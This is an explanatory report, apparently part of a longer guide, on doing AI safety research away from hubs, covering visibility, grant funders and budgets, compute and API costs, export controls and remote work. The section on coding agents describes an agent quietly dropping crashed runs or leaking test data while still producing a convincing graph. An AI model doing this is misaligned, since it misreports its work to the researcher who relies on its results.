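Optimists argue that good posts find readers wherever the author lives. On the forums, a moderator checks every newcomer's first post, and one interested Alignment Forum member is then enough to promote it. Machine-learning conferences are another route, and the largest ones hide authors' names from reviewers. Most of the AI safety papers accepted at ICLR and ICML in 2026 had no traceable link to the field's own organisations or funders, so knowing people there clearly isn't a requirement. However, most of their authors presumably had a university post or a company job, so these papers don't show that someone working alone does equally well.

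Sceptics reply that work gets more attention when people know its author. The doctoral student who applied twice to the Alignment Forum got an answer only after a co-author contacted a moderator. arXiv's endorsement rule makes personal contacts part of the admission process. Researchers at hubs also see each other's unpublished drafts, so they may already know and like a paper when it appears.

Both sides could be right about different stages. Personal connections probably matter most for getting the first 20 readers, who must decide whether to open something by an unfamiliar author. Quality matters more once they have read it, because few people will recommend or build on a bad post, even by a friend. If so, the greatest loss is good posts that never get those first readers, and nobody can count them by looking at the posts that succeeded.

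Nobody seems to have published figures on how votes or citations vary with where AI safety authors live. Pseudonyms make this hard to study, and a simple comparison would be misleading anyway, because authors at hubs are more likely to be experienced and paid. LessWrong could learn more by hiding authors' names and scores from a random half of readers for two days after each post appears, then comparing how the two halves vote on posts by new and established users.

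### Practical ways to get noticed

A replication is a good first project for an unknown author, since people who care about the original result already have a reason to read it. The author should choose a recent paper with public code, repeat its central experiment and change one thing, such as the model or dataset. A failed replication can be just as useful, but the author should show it to the original researchers before publishing, who may spot a mistake in the setup and will be less likely to feel ambushed.

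Open tools can attract attention for longer than a post can. A researcher who has written code to clean a dataset or run an evaluation can release it with installation instructions and an example that users can get working in five minutes. Each user then has a reason to mention the author's work. But users also report bugs, so a small tool the author can maintain is better than an ambitious one that stops working after a month.

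Short summaries of papers are easier to produce. Many busy researchers at hubs will read 400 words on what a paper found and where it might be wrong. A summary of several papers on one narrow question is more useful than a summary of one famous paper, which dozens of people have probably already written. The author should write it without much help from AI, because anyone can now generate a passable summary in seconds and readers will be looking for the author's own judgement about which results to believe.

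The most direct method is to message the people whose work one has built on. A good message includes the paper's title, the new result in two sentences, a link to a short write-up and one question that the recipient can answer in a few minutes. "Did you see the same drop with the larger model?" is much easier to answer than a request for general feedback on 30 pages. If there is no reply, it is reasonable to write once more after a week or two, as the stranger who emailed Daniel Murfet about alignment did.

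The same approach works for finding an arXiv endorser. Most abstract pages have a link that shows which authors can endorse others, so an applicant can start with the papers they cite and send a draft to one suitable person at a time, since arXiv considers it inappropriate to email many endorsers at once. An endorser is also more likely to agree if they have already seen the applicant's comments or replication, so it helps to make contact months before the paper is ready. Someone in a remote mentored programme can ask early on whether their mentor can endorse them or submit the team's paper.

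## Funding independent research by grant

A researcher with a few good results and no employer can apply for a grant to keep working. The grant can pay their living costs for a fixed period, usually between a few weeks and two years, and many funders support people wherever they live. Grants are one of the few ways to do AI safety research full-time in a city with no AI safety jobs.

Older advice about where to apply is often wrong, because two of the main funding sources changed in 2026. In August, EA Funds, the grantmaking arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism, closed the Long-Term Future Fund and replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling almost $35 million, or about $42,000 per grant. In September, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder in AI safety, handed its programme for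 individuals to BlueDot Impact, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

### From application to final report

Most applications are short. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* describes a form that takes about 45 minutes. Applicants send examples of recent work, milestones, a simple budget and an explanation of how the work could reduce catastrophic risks. If an application is promising, BlueDot may ask a follow-up question, consult an expert or contact a reference, and it interviews some applicants before deciding. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* limits the proposal and personal statement to 250 words each and the budget to half a page. An applicant can't prove much in that space, so linked work, such as a published replication or a paper from a remote mentored programme, probably matters more than the prose because the reviewer can check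 it.

Paying successful applicants can be difficult. Grants to individuals were among the grants that created the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Many of these unusual grants took a disproportionate amount of time, which the fund's outgoing head gave as one reason for leaving.

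A fiscal sponsor can solve part of the problem. This is an established organisation that receives money for someone who has no legal entity, handles the paperwork and passes the money on. According to *Find funding fast*, Manifund, a website where people post funding proposals in public, did this for a grant round in summer 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a stricter version, set out in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The funders sign an agreement with a host organisation and pay only that organisation. AISI expected to pair independent researchers with a host. Doctoral students couldn't lead a project unless their university also employed them.

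The timing of payments matters a great deal to people without savings. According to *Rapid Grants*, BlueDot pays its smaller awards in a lump sum. The Alignment Project normally pays a month in arrears, after the host has reported on progress, so somebody has to cover the first month's costs.

A grantee also has to deal with tax alone. BlueDot calls its Career Transition Grants fellowship grants, and under its agreement the grantee is neither an employee nor a contractor. BlueDot doesn't issue American tax forms or give tax advice. No employer deducts tax each month or pays for sick leave, and a grantee who spends the whole sum may get a large tax bill the following year.

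Reporting ranges from light to fairly demanding. A Rapid Grant requires one short report within 60 days of the end, and BlueDot must approve any major change of plan. Career Transition Grant holders send brief weekly updates and have regular check-ins. Alignment Project grantees typically have monthly calls with a researcher at AISI and submit a final report. Some funders also ask about other income. For example, anyone who finds a full-time job during a Career Transition Grant must tell BlueDot and return the remaining money.

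Researchers generally have to arrange their next grant themselves. In an older question-and-answer session, the Long-Term Future Fund said it sometimes forwarded applications to other funders but had no systematic way of helping grantees find more money, beyond letting them apply for renewal. If a funder takes two months to answer, a cautious researcher will apply three months before their money runs out. For someone on a six-month grant, that is halfway through, when they may have few results to show.

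### The main funders in late 2026

| Funder | Size | Length | Share of applicants funded | Decision time | Applicants abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Typically $10,000–150,000 | Varies | Not published; 30% at its predecessor in 2022–23 | 6–8 weeks, currently longer | Takes applications from anyone |
| Coefficient Giving's individual programme (until September 2026) | Varied | A few months to a full degree | Not published | About 6 weeks | Any country |
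| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000–200,000 | Agreed with each grantee | Not published | About 2 weeks | Yes, except 23 countries and territories |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | Varies | Not published | About 5 days | Yes, with the same exceptions |
| Manifund | Up to $500,000 | Varies | 5.7% in one 2026 round | Sometimes days | Ask before applying |
| Alignment Project (closed) | £50,000–1 million | 6–24 months | At most 7.5% | 8–10 weeks planned | Any country, through a host |

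The Transformative AI Fund accepts applications from individuals and organisations at any time. It has one full-time grantmaker and had not published any grants by 1 November, so applicants can't yet judge how selective it is. The Long-Term Future Fund's record gives only a rough idea of what to expect. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* reports that the fund approved 34 of 211 applications in 2020 (16%) and 263 of 878 in the year to March 2023 (30%). But Bergal (2023), who worked on the fund, wrote that it raised its standards at the end of 2022 because it had less money available. Under the new standard, it would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. The Long-Term Future Fund made only 20 grants in 2025.

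Coefficient Giving still has far more money than any other funder in the field, but it finds most of its grants through its own research and now refers individual applicants to BlueDot. Coefficient's programme was open to applicants in any country, but BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including India, China, Russia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. India and China alone have more than a third of the world's people. Researchers in the excluded places can try a fund with different rules, such as the Berlin-based GTR AI Safety Fund, which supports individuals with no geographic focus and aims to reply within 21 days. They would first need to check that it can pay them.

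By late 2026, BlueDot had awarded 84 Career Transition Grants totalling $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000, and 1,362 Rapid Grants totalling $4.3 million, an average of about $3,200. Most Rapid Grants must pay for something small, such as a conference trip or a few weeks of part-time work. Career Transition Grants are for people who will work full-time, and BlueDot doesn't allow recipients to hold even a part-time job alongside the grant.

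Manifund combines public fundraising with regranting, in which donors provide a budget and let someone who knows the field decide how to spend it. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). Across all its programmes, Manifund distributed $7.05 million to about 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026, an average of roughly $42,000 each. Its Falcon Fund mostly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide in about a week.

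A recent $1 million round run by grantmaking.ai, a public database of projects seeking money, funded 33 of 581 applications, with an average grant of $30,303. According to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*, individuals could apply without a legal entity. Reviewers endorsed 91 applications, so at least 58 endorsed applications received no funding. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that let people correct them, had a similar acceptance rate in its first round, choosing eight of more than 100 applicants.

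Public money comes in larger amounts and goes mainly to established researchers. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications to the Alignment Project's first round, of which AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. AISI had told career changers that they were less likely to succeed without evidence of completed work in the field. AISI promised another round in summer 2026 when it announced the grants, but its *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. AISI still expects to run other academic grant programmes.

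### A twelve-month budget in Warsaw

The example below estimates the cost of a year of research for someone living alone in Warsaw. The prices are round assumptions, and an applicant should replace each with a local quote.

| Item | Assumed cost for 12 months |
|---|---|
| Rent, food and other living costs, at $2,000 a month | $24,000 |
| Health and other insurance | $4,000 |
| Desk in a shared office, at $200 a month | $2,400 |
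| Computing | $3,000 |
| Two trips to London and one conference | $4,600 |
| Income tax | $7,000 |
| **Total** | **$45,000** |

The researcher needs $28,000 after tax for living costs and insurance. At a 20% tax rate, they keep 80 cents of each dollar, so they must request $28,000 divided by 0.8, which is $35,000. Adding 20% to $28,000 would give $33,600, leaving them $1,120 short after tax.

This calculation assumes that the desk, computing and travel are deductible business expenses. If the tax office treats the entire grant as income, the researcher needs $38,000 divided by 0.8, or $47,500. If it treats the grant as a tax-free scholarship, $38,000 is enough. The $9,500 difference would pay for about two and a half months of work, so an hour with an accountant before applying could be well worth the fee.

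The budget has no reserve. Adding a 10% reserve would bring it to $49,500 and give some protection against a broken laptop or a change in the exchange rate. The researcher receives dollars but pays rent in złoty, and BlueDot warns that transfer fees and currency conversion may reduce the amount received.

If this person needs $3,750 a month, the largest Rapid Grant would support them for just over five months, and an average grant from the grantmaking.ai round for about eight. A full year of funding would be well within the usual range of the Transformative AI Fund or a Career Transition Grant. The Alignment Project's minimum grant of £50,000 would be more than they need, unless they hired someone or ran expensive experiments. Free computing credits could also reduce their costs.

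### Whether small grants are a good way to fund research

Grants to individuals outside a hub are cheap. The stipend for one Astra fellow in Berkeley is $42,000 over five months, not counting offices or staff. That is nearly enough to support a researcher in Warsaw for a full year. The comparison leaves out the mentoring and contacts that Astra fellows get, but a funder with a fixed budget can support many more months of work in a cheaper city.

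Speed is another advantage. When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund, it argued that applicants who can't get money in time may choose something safer, such as a PhD or a secure job where they would do less good. A delay of even a few weeks can end a project if the applicant has no savings to cover rent.

EA Funds also expects open applications to turn up ideas that no funder would have thought to request. It accepts that most grants will achieve little because it expects an occasional great success to make up for the rest. This strategy is reasonable for a donor who supports hundreds of projects, but it is riskier for a grantee, who has only one career. EA Funds made its case while asking for donations, so it had a reason to present its approach favorably.

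Some grantmakers have doubted whether people should work alone. A Long-Term Future Fund manager wrote that it is hard to do great work independently, and wanted applicants to make a compelling case that no organisation would be a good home for them. Other managers worried more about bad incentives inside established organisations, especially universities, and were more willing to support independent research. A supervisor can stop a researcher from wasting three months on a flawed experiment, but can also push them towards whatever is easiest to publish.

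BlueDot's weekly updates and check-ins may catch a stalled project, but they are a weak substitute for a supervisor, because the person reading the updates may know little about the method and can't spend hours on each grantee. BlueDot listed 18 staff in November 2026, some of whom run courses. Rejected applicants often get even less feedback. The Alignment Project gave feedback to shortlisted applicants but told the others in advance that they wouldn't get individual comments.

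Short grants can also influence which questions people study. Someone who must apply for more money in three months has a strong reason to choose an experiment that will work by then over a difficult theoretical problem, which may take a year to yield progress a reviewer can recognise.

A grant is therefore most useful to someone who already knows how to choose a question and check their own results. A beginner will probably learn more in a mentored programme, and a small grant can help them afford it. BlueDot's Rapid Grants can cover time and living costs, so someone offered an unpaid place on SPAR could request enough money to work fewer hours elsewhere for three months.

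### What grantees have gone on to do

Nearly all the published evidence on independent grantees consists of successes chosen by the funders. Manifund's list includes Joseph Bloom, who had been working independently for six months when two regrantors gave him $25,000 in July 2023, which paid for another six months. Bloom used the money to release SAE Lens, a software library for finding interpretable patterns inside language models, and to work with Google DeepMind on a related project. He now leads work on model transparency at AISI. Neuronpedia, which now makes interpretability tools that DeepMind and Anthropic use, received its first funding, a $2,500 grant, also in July 2023.

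Robert Long, a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, received a $7,200 grant in October 2023. It paid for him to do research for five weeks that he would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and assessed the possible welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 model.

In 2023, Manifund's regrantors gave $143,000 to Timaeus, an organisation that grew partly out of Daniel Murfet's ideas about singular learning theory. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, to which Coefficient Giving granted $160 million. Manifund's largest claim is that if the first grants had been shares in a company, they would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on regranting in total.

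That calculation measures how much money Timaeus attracted later, which depends on what other funders thought of it. If those funders share Manifund's tastes or rely on its judgement, they could all make the same mistake. Manifund also argues that a few great successes are enough to prove the value of its programme. This may be true for donors, if the successes are large enough and wouldn't have happened anyway. But a list of successes doesn't show what happens to the typical grantee, which a person needs to know when deciding whether to leave a job for a grant.

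Coefficient Giving's programme page has four similar stories. One recipient, Alexandra Souly, left a software job at Microsoft, took a master's degree in London and now tests frontier models at AISI. Another, Bryce Cai, changed his plan after SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship, and he now works there full-time. Cai estimated that he would have made the move several months later without the grant. If that is typical, many grants mainly make career changes happen sooner, as BlueDot's staff thought their 2022 course had done for most of the graduates who entered the field.

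Most of the people in these stories now work for an organisation, several of them in London. Cecil Abungu, by contrast, used a year-long grant in 2020 to help him move from constitutional law to AI governance, and a second grant supported his doctorate at Cambridge. He continued to work with ILINA, which trains and supports AI governance researchers in Africa. None of the stories is about someone who has lived on grants for many years, so they are better evidence that a grant can lead to a job than that grants can replace a job in the long term.

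Nobody seems to have published a study of every individual a fund supported in a given year. The Long-Term Future Fund has unusually good data for such a study, because its managers gave applications numerical ratings and then raised the rating needed for funding at the end of 2022. Researchers could compare earlier grantees with later applicants who had the same ratings but were not funded.

### Whether funders favour people they know

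Recommendations influence some decisions. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) explained a grant to the researcher Shahar Avin, it mentioned his past work and said that "multiple people we trust" had recommended him. BlueDot tells applicants for Rapid Grants that they are more likely to succeed if they have taken or taught one of its courses, or are active in the AI safety or biosecurity community. Its Career Transition Grants require no previous connection, and it contacts references only if their answers could change the decision.

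Funders have practical reasons to rely on people they trust. Assessing a stranger takes longer, and a grantmaker can't spend a week investigating a request for $5,000. A former mentor can say in five minutes whether the applicant finishes projects, admits mistakes and works well without supervision, none of which is easy to see in a paper. But relying on trusted contacts puts good researchers at a disadvantage if the funder doesn't know anyone who has worked with them.

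Networks also affect who gets invited to apply. Manifund acknowledges that a grantmaker's contacts, location and expertise limit which opportunities they notice, and it presents regranting as a partial solution because many people with different contacts can notice more. But each regrantor is still limited by their own contacts. Manifund's list of regrants shows that Neel Nanda asked the research organisation Forethought to apply and then gave it $200,000. Nanda thought highly of its work, and this may well have been an excellent grant, but an unknown researcher is much less likely to receive such an invitation.

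*We're building grantmaking.ai* says the largest funders are especially well suited to supporting repeat grantees and opportunities already in their networks, and that independent researchers often fall outside those networks. Grantmaking.ai's creators had an interest in identifying this gap, since they were building something to fill it. But the outgoing head of the Long-Term Future Fund made a similar point, and hoped the fund's successor would remain a place where people can apply "without needing an introduction". A commenter on the announcement of the fund's closing expected many recipients of its remaining money to be friends and former colleagues of the people giving it away, and thought this was unavoidable in such a small field.

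It is harder to tell whether living outside a hub reduces an applicant's chances. A few funders state preferences or limits on location. In its 2026 call, the Foresight Institute strongly favoured people who would work in person at its centres in San Francisco or Berlin, and a safety fund run by the company Mercor accepts only applicants in the United States or Britain. Most of the funders in the table state no such preference, but an unstated one would be hard to detect.

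The Alignment Project provides the best available figures on location. People from 42 countries applied, but the 60 funded projects came from only eight, according to a listing on Granted AI, a website for finding grants. If each country had sent 19 applications and every application had the same chance of success, about 32 countries would have had at least one winner. But applications were almost certainly much less evenly spread, and a country that sent only five would have had about a two-in-three chance of getting nothing, even if AISI had judged them all fairly. Without the number of applications from each country, nobody outside AISI can tell how much of the fall from 42 to eight came from weaker proposals, bias or chance.

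Country is also a crude measure of distance from a hub. AISI's announcement highlights projects led by professors at Yale and MIT, who live far from both San Francisco and London but work at famous universities. Their success is weak evidence of how someone working alone in a small American town would fare.

Public grant databases list the people who got money but not those who were refused. If half of a fund's grantees lived in Berkeley, this could mean that the fund preferred applicants from Berkeley, that half of the applicants lived there, or that some grantees had used the money to move there. The databases also omit people who never applied because they had no one to name as a reference.

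A reference can come from outside a hub. A mentor on a remote programme has seen the applicant work for three months, and a researcher whose result the applicant replicated can judge how careful the replication was. Applicants should ask these referees before submitting the form and send them the proposal, so that they can comment on the plan as well as the applicant's character.

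## Getting computing power and model access from outside a laboratory

A researcher whose grant covers their rent can still lack the models or processors their project needs. How much this matters depends on the research. A mathematician working on singular learning theory needs little more than papers and a laptop, while someone who wants to study a model before its release needs the developer's permission.

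### What each kind of research needs

| Kind of research | What it needs | Who can do it outside a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Papers and time | Anyone |
| Behavioural testing | An account that lets a program send prompts to a model | Anyone in a country the developer serves |
| Interpretability | A model's weights and at least one powerful processor | Anyone who can pay, though the largest models are expensive |
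| Training experiments | The same, for more hours | Most people for small models, almost nobody for the largest |
| Study of unreleased models | The developer's permission | A few institutions that the developer chooses |

Behavioural testing means sending a model many prompts and studying its answers. Researchers usually do this through an API, which lets their code send prompts and collect replies over the internet. Interpretability researchers also need the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT keep the weights secret.

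Living far from a hub makes little difference for the first four kinds of research. Even a researcher in Berkeley who rents a processor uses one in a distant data centre, and a slow home connection is enough because the model and data can stay in the data centre.

Even Anthropic's fellows will "primarily use external infrastructure", such as open-source models and public APIs, the company tells applicants. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from the fellowship, Anthropic reports. In one project, fellows found that a model could pick up another model's preference for owls from number sequences the other model had written. But fellows also get close mentoring and about $15,000 a month for computing, or $60,000 over four months. The programme accepts remote fellows in Britain, the United States and Canada, according to Built In's *This Anthropic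 Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*.

### Free credits and who can get them

Behavioural tests are fairly cheap. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the October 2026 price of both GPT-6.1 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro as $2 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $10 per million output tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much. Suppose a researcher writes 1,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each and sends each prompt five times, getting an answer of 2,000 tokens each time. With either of the two cheaper models, the input would cost $10 and the output $100.

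Testing agents costs more, because an agent rereads its earlier steps each time it acts. If each of 500 tasks uses a million input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, the bill is $1,100 before any discount for repeated input.

OpenAI offers safety researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, which expire after 12 months. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* limits the offer to non-profits that do research and to people affiliated with a university or other research organisation, in countries where OpenAI sells API access. OpenAI is especially interested in researchers with little money, but the affiliation rule excludes many of those with the least. An independent researcher could ask a co-author with a university post to apply.

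OpenAI reviews applications every three months and sends credits about four to six weeks after each review. Someone who just misses a review could wait more than four months for $1,000 in credits. Applicants should check that the programme is still open before writing a proposal.

Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives API credits for safety and alignment research. In 2025, it received thousands of applications a month and reviewed them on the first Monday of each month, according to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*. In June 2026, Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API?* still directed alignment researchers to the program. With so many applicants, it makes sense for researchers to have another way to pay for API use.

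The most generous offers are for academics. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that OpenAI will give 100,000 academic researchers free access to its most advanced models through 2027, and that each can invite four collaborators from their own institution. Anthropic has opened 10,000 free or discounted places for scientists, but the head of a laboratory at a university or non-profit has to register first. A doctoral student in Madison can benefit from both offers, but an independent researcher probably can't, even if they live near OpenAI.

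Anthropic also gives up to $50,000 in credits per scientific project and says any researcher can apply. The Decoder reported that Anthropic excluded applicants from countries including China, Russia and Iran when it launched the scheme. The credits are for advancing science with AI, so most alignment projects fit the External Researcher Access Program better.

Safety researchers who receive free credits must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, and OpenAI tells those who lose their accounts by mistake to appeal through its help centre. Someone who studies how to get harmful answers out of models runs a real risk of losing an account this way. A researcher who knows an OpenAI employee may be able to get the account restored faster than one who doesn't.

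Safeguards can also distort results. When Anthropic announced the return of its Fable 5 model in summer 2026, it said that a screening system would pass blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A researcher who doesn't record which model answered each prompt could mistake one model's behaviour for the other's.

### The cost of a small experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training a model on bad medical advice makes it give harmful answers about other subjects. They download an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters (weights), which takes up about 16 GB and fits on one processor with 80 GB of memory. They then fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples.

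The researcher has 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each and goes through them twice, making 10 million tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

6 × 8 billion × 10 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

A processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in 20 minutes. The researcher allows an hour per run, to leave time for loading the model and generating answers. The researcher compares four versions of the training data and repeats each five times, because the result of a single run may depend on chance. This makes 20 runs.

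Each of the 20 models then answers 1,000 test questions, and a stronger model, accessed through an API, grades the answers. The grading estimate uses GPT-6.1 Sol's prices. The rental price of $3 an hour and the storage cost are assumptions, which a researcher should replace with current quotes.

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 20 hours at $3 | $60 |
| Debugging and failed runs | 40 hours at $3 | $120 |
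| Text sent to the grader | 14 million tokens at $2 per million | $28 |
| Grader's replies | 4 million tokens at $10 per million | $40 |
| Storage | One month | $12 |
| **Total** | | **$260** |

If processors cost twice as much, the total would be $440. At the lower price, the $3,000 for computing in the Warsaw budget would pay for 11 experiments, so the researcher's living costs are a much bigger obstacle than the cost of processors.

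An interpretability experiment on the same model needs less computation but can need far more storage. A typical model of this size has 32 layers and produces 4,096 numbers in each layer for every token. Saving these for 10 million tokens takes about 82 GB for one layer and 2.6 TB for all 32. Researchers can avoid most of this storage by choosing a few layers in advance or analysing the numbers without saving them.

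### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

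Other measures suggest a longer gap. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap since January 2026 at 4 months. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that used 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones. The private benchmarks may be a better guide, because developers can train their models to do well on public ones.

Kimi's results also vary with the test. Willison reports that in October it scored above every closed model except Opus 5.5 on one widely used index. But it came 13th in a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions in which people used models as agents, according to 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT Home.

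A lag of three or even eight months matters little for many projects. Someone developing a new interpretability method can test it on an old model, and someone studying behaviour can use the closed models through an API. The delay matters more to a researcher who wants to look inside a model for an ability or tendency that only the newest models have.

Cost is a bigger limitation. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 5.6 TB, or 1.4 TB when compressed, according to the IT Home article. Even the compressed version would need at least 18 processors with 80 GB each. At $3 an hour each, they would cost $54 an hour, or $3,240 for 60 hours. Training the model would require many more. A remote researcher with a small budget therefore has to work on models far smaller than the one in Raschka's headline figure, and these are presumably much further behind.

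Shared services can make it cheaper to study the internals of large models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University in Boston, keeps open-weight models loaded on its own processors. A researcher at home writes a short program specifying which internal values to read or change, and the service runs it on the shared model and sends back the results. Users don't each have to rent enough processors to hold a separate copy. Researchers planning a project around the service need to know which models it currently runs and whether they qualify for access.

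Another advantage of open weights is that the developer can't take them back. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A researcher who has saved a copy can repeat an experiment years later, while a company can withdraw a closed model at any time. But researchers should still read the licence before they share a modified version. Moonshot AI's download page for the *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* weights lists a licence specific to that model.

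### What companies keep inside

Companies don't give most outsiders their unreleased models, the weights of their closed models or users' conversations with their models. Anthropic says its External Researcher Access Program can't provide non-public models.

AI companies restrict outside access to model weights and unreleased models partly for security, because anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards. They also limit access to some finished models. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic released it only to a small number of trusted partners. Companies also want to protect commercial secrets, since competitors could learn from an unreleased model what a company is about to sell.

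Privacy is the main obstacle to sharing conversations. In spring 2026, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers wrote questions, and Claude answered them for every conversation. The researchers saw only categories and percentages, so they couldn't read the conversations to check whether Claude had sorted them correctly. They first tested their questions on a public set of conversations, but people in that set used AI more casually. Some questions that had worked well on the public set gave misleading categories on the private data.

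Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and is still deciding whether to expand it. It has published the combined results for anyone to analyse, and researchers who want access can fill in a form. The Oxford group took part from outside a hub, so distance alone didn't rule people out. But all three groups belonged to well-known institutions. An independent researcher who wants to work on private data or models will probably have to join such a group first.

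### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models kept working. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

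Researchers abroad therefore lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, as did Americans. Few safety projects could have depended on a three-day-old model, and nobody seems to have documented one that the order stopped. The clearest complaint came from Legion, a legal technology company that sued because its Canadian teams had lost access, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The order was the first use of US export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

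A second order could affect foreigners much more than Americans. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig tells companies to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic could comply without cutting off Americans. An order with the same wording would stop a Polish citizen in Berkeley from using the model but not an American in Warsaw, so moving to a hub wouldn't give foreign researchers access.

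The government can also influence who gets a new model first. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 initially to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. A person working alone is unlikely to be such a partner, whatever country they live in. The government reportedly finished a voluntary framework for these decisions in August but has not published it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

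Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, staff in London at the UK's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, could lose the model access they now have through their employer.

A remote researcher can prepare by saving every model output as it arrives and running the main experiment on models from two developers, including at least one open-weight model if the project allows it.

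### Coding agents and working alone

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, runs it and fixes the errors with little supervision. In the fine-tuning experiment above, an agent could write the training script, start the 20 runs and draw the graphs. A philosopher with a good question can now often get a first result without the engineer they would have needed not long ago.

There is little direct evidence on how much time this saves in research. METR used conversations from Anthropic's pilot to have Claude estimate how long coding tasks would have taken without AI, then compared those estimates with the time the tasks actually took. Its early results suggest that newer models save considerably more time than older ones. Claude's estimates correlated with developers' times in an earlier study, but they could still be consistently too high. People also choose which tasks to give an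 agent, and probably pick those it does well. METR plans to study next how much AI speeds up researchers' work.

AI agents may help remote researchers catch up, because a person with no colleagues gains more from an assistant than a team of five engineers does. But people at the leading companies can use stronger unreleased models and run many more agents at once. Writing good code is also less of an advantage when everyone has an agent, so a remote applicant may now need to show good judgement about which experiments are worth running.

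The greater danger for someone working alone is a mistake that nobody notices. An agent might drop the runs that crashed, or let test questions slip into the training data, and still produce a convincing graph. In a laboratory, a colleague might ask why one bar looks too high. A solo researcher can grade 50 randomly chosen answers by hand, then shuffle the labels that show which training data each model received. If the effect remains after the shuffle, the analysis has a bug. The researcher can also ask someone from a reading group to run the code on another computer before publication.

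## Working with collaborators at a distance

A researcher working alone can catch some mistakes by grading answers by hand or shuffling labels, but a collaborator who knows the project will catch more. For a researcher outside a hub, that collaborator usually lives in another city. Most evidence on how distributed teams perform comes from universities and large companies. It suggests that distance does the most harm while people are choosing a problem or learning the job, and much less once they know what to do.

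### Choosing a problem

The largest study, *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022), covers 20 million journal articles published between 1960 and 2020. It compares teams based in one city with teams spread across two or more. Nature published the study in November 2023, according to Oxford Martin School's *Remote collaborations deliver fewer scientific breakthroughs, says Oxford Martin research* (2023).

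Lin and colleagues used later citations to estimate how much each paper disrupted its field. Suppose that *a* later papers cite the paper but none of its references, *b* cite both, and *c* cite only the references. The disruption score is then:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 120 cite only the references, the score is (60 − 20) / 200, or 0.2. A high score means that later authors mostly cite the paper without citing the work it built on. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, while the 2001 paper on the human genome, which built on much earlier work, scores −0.017.

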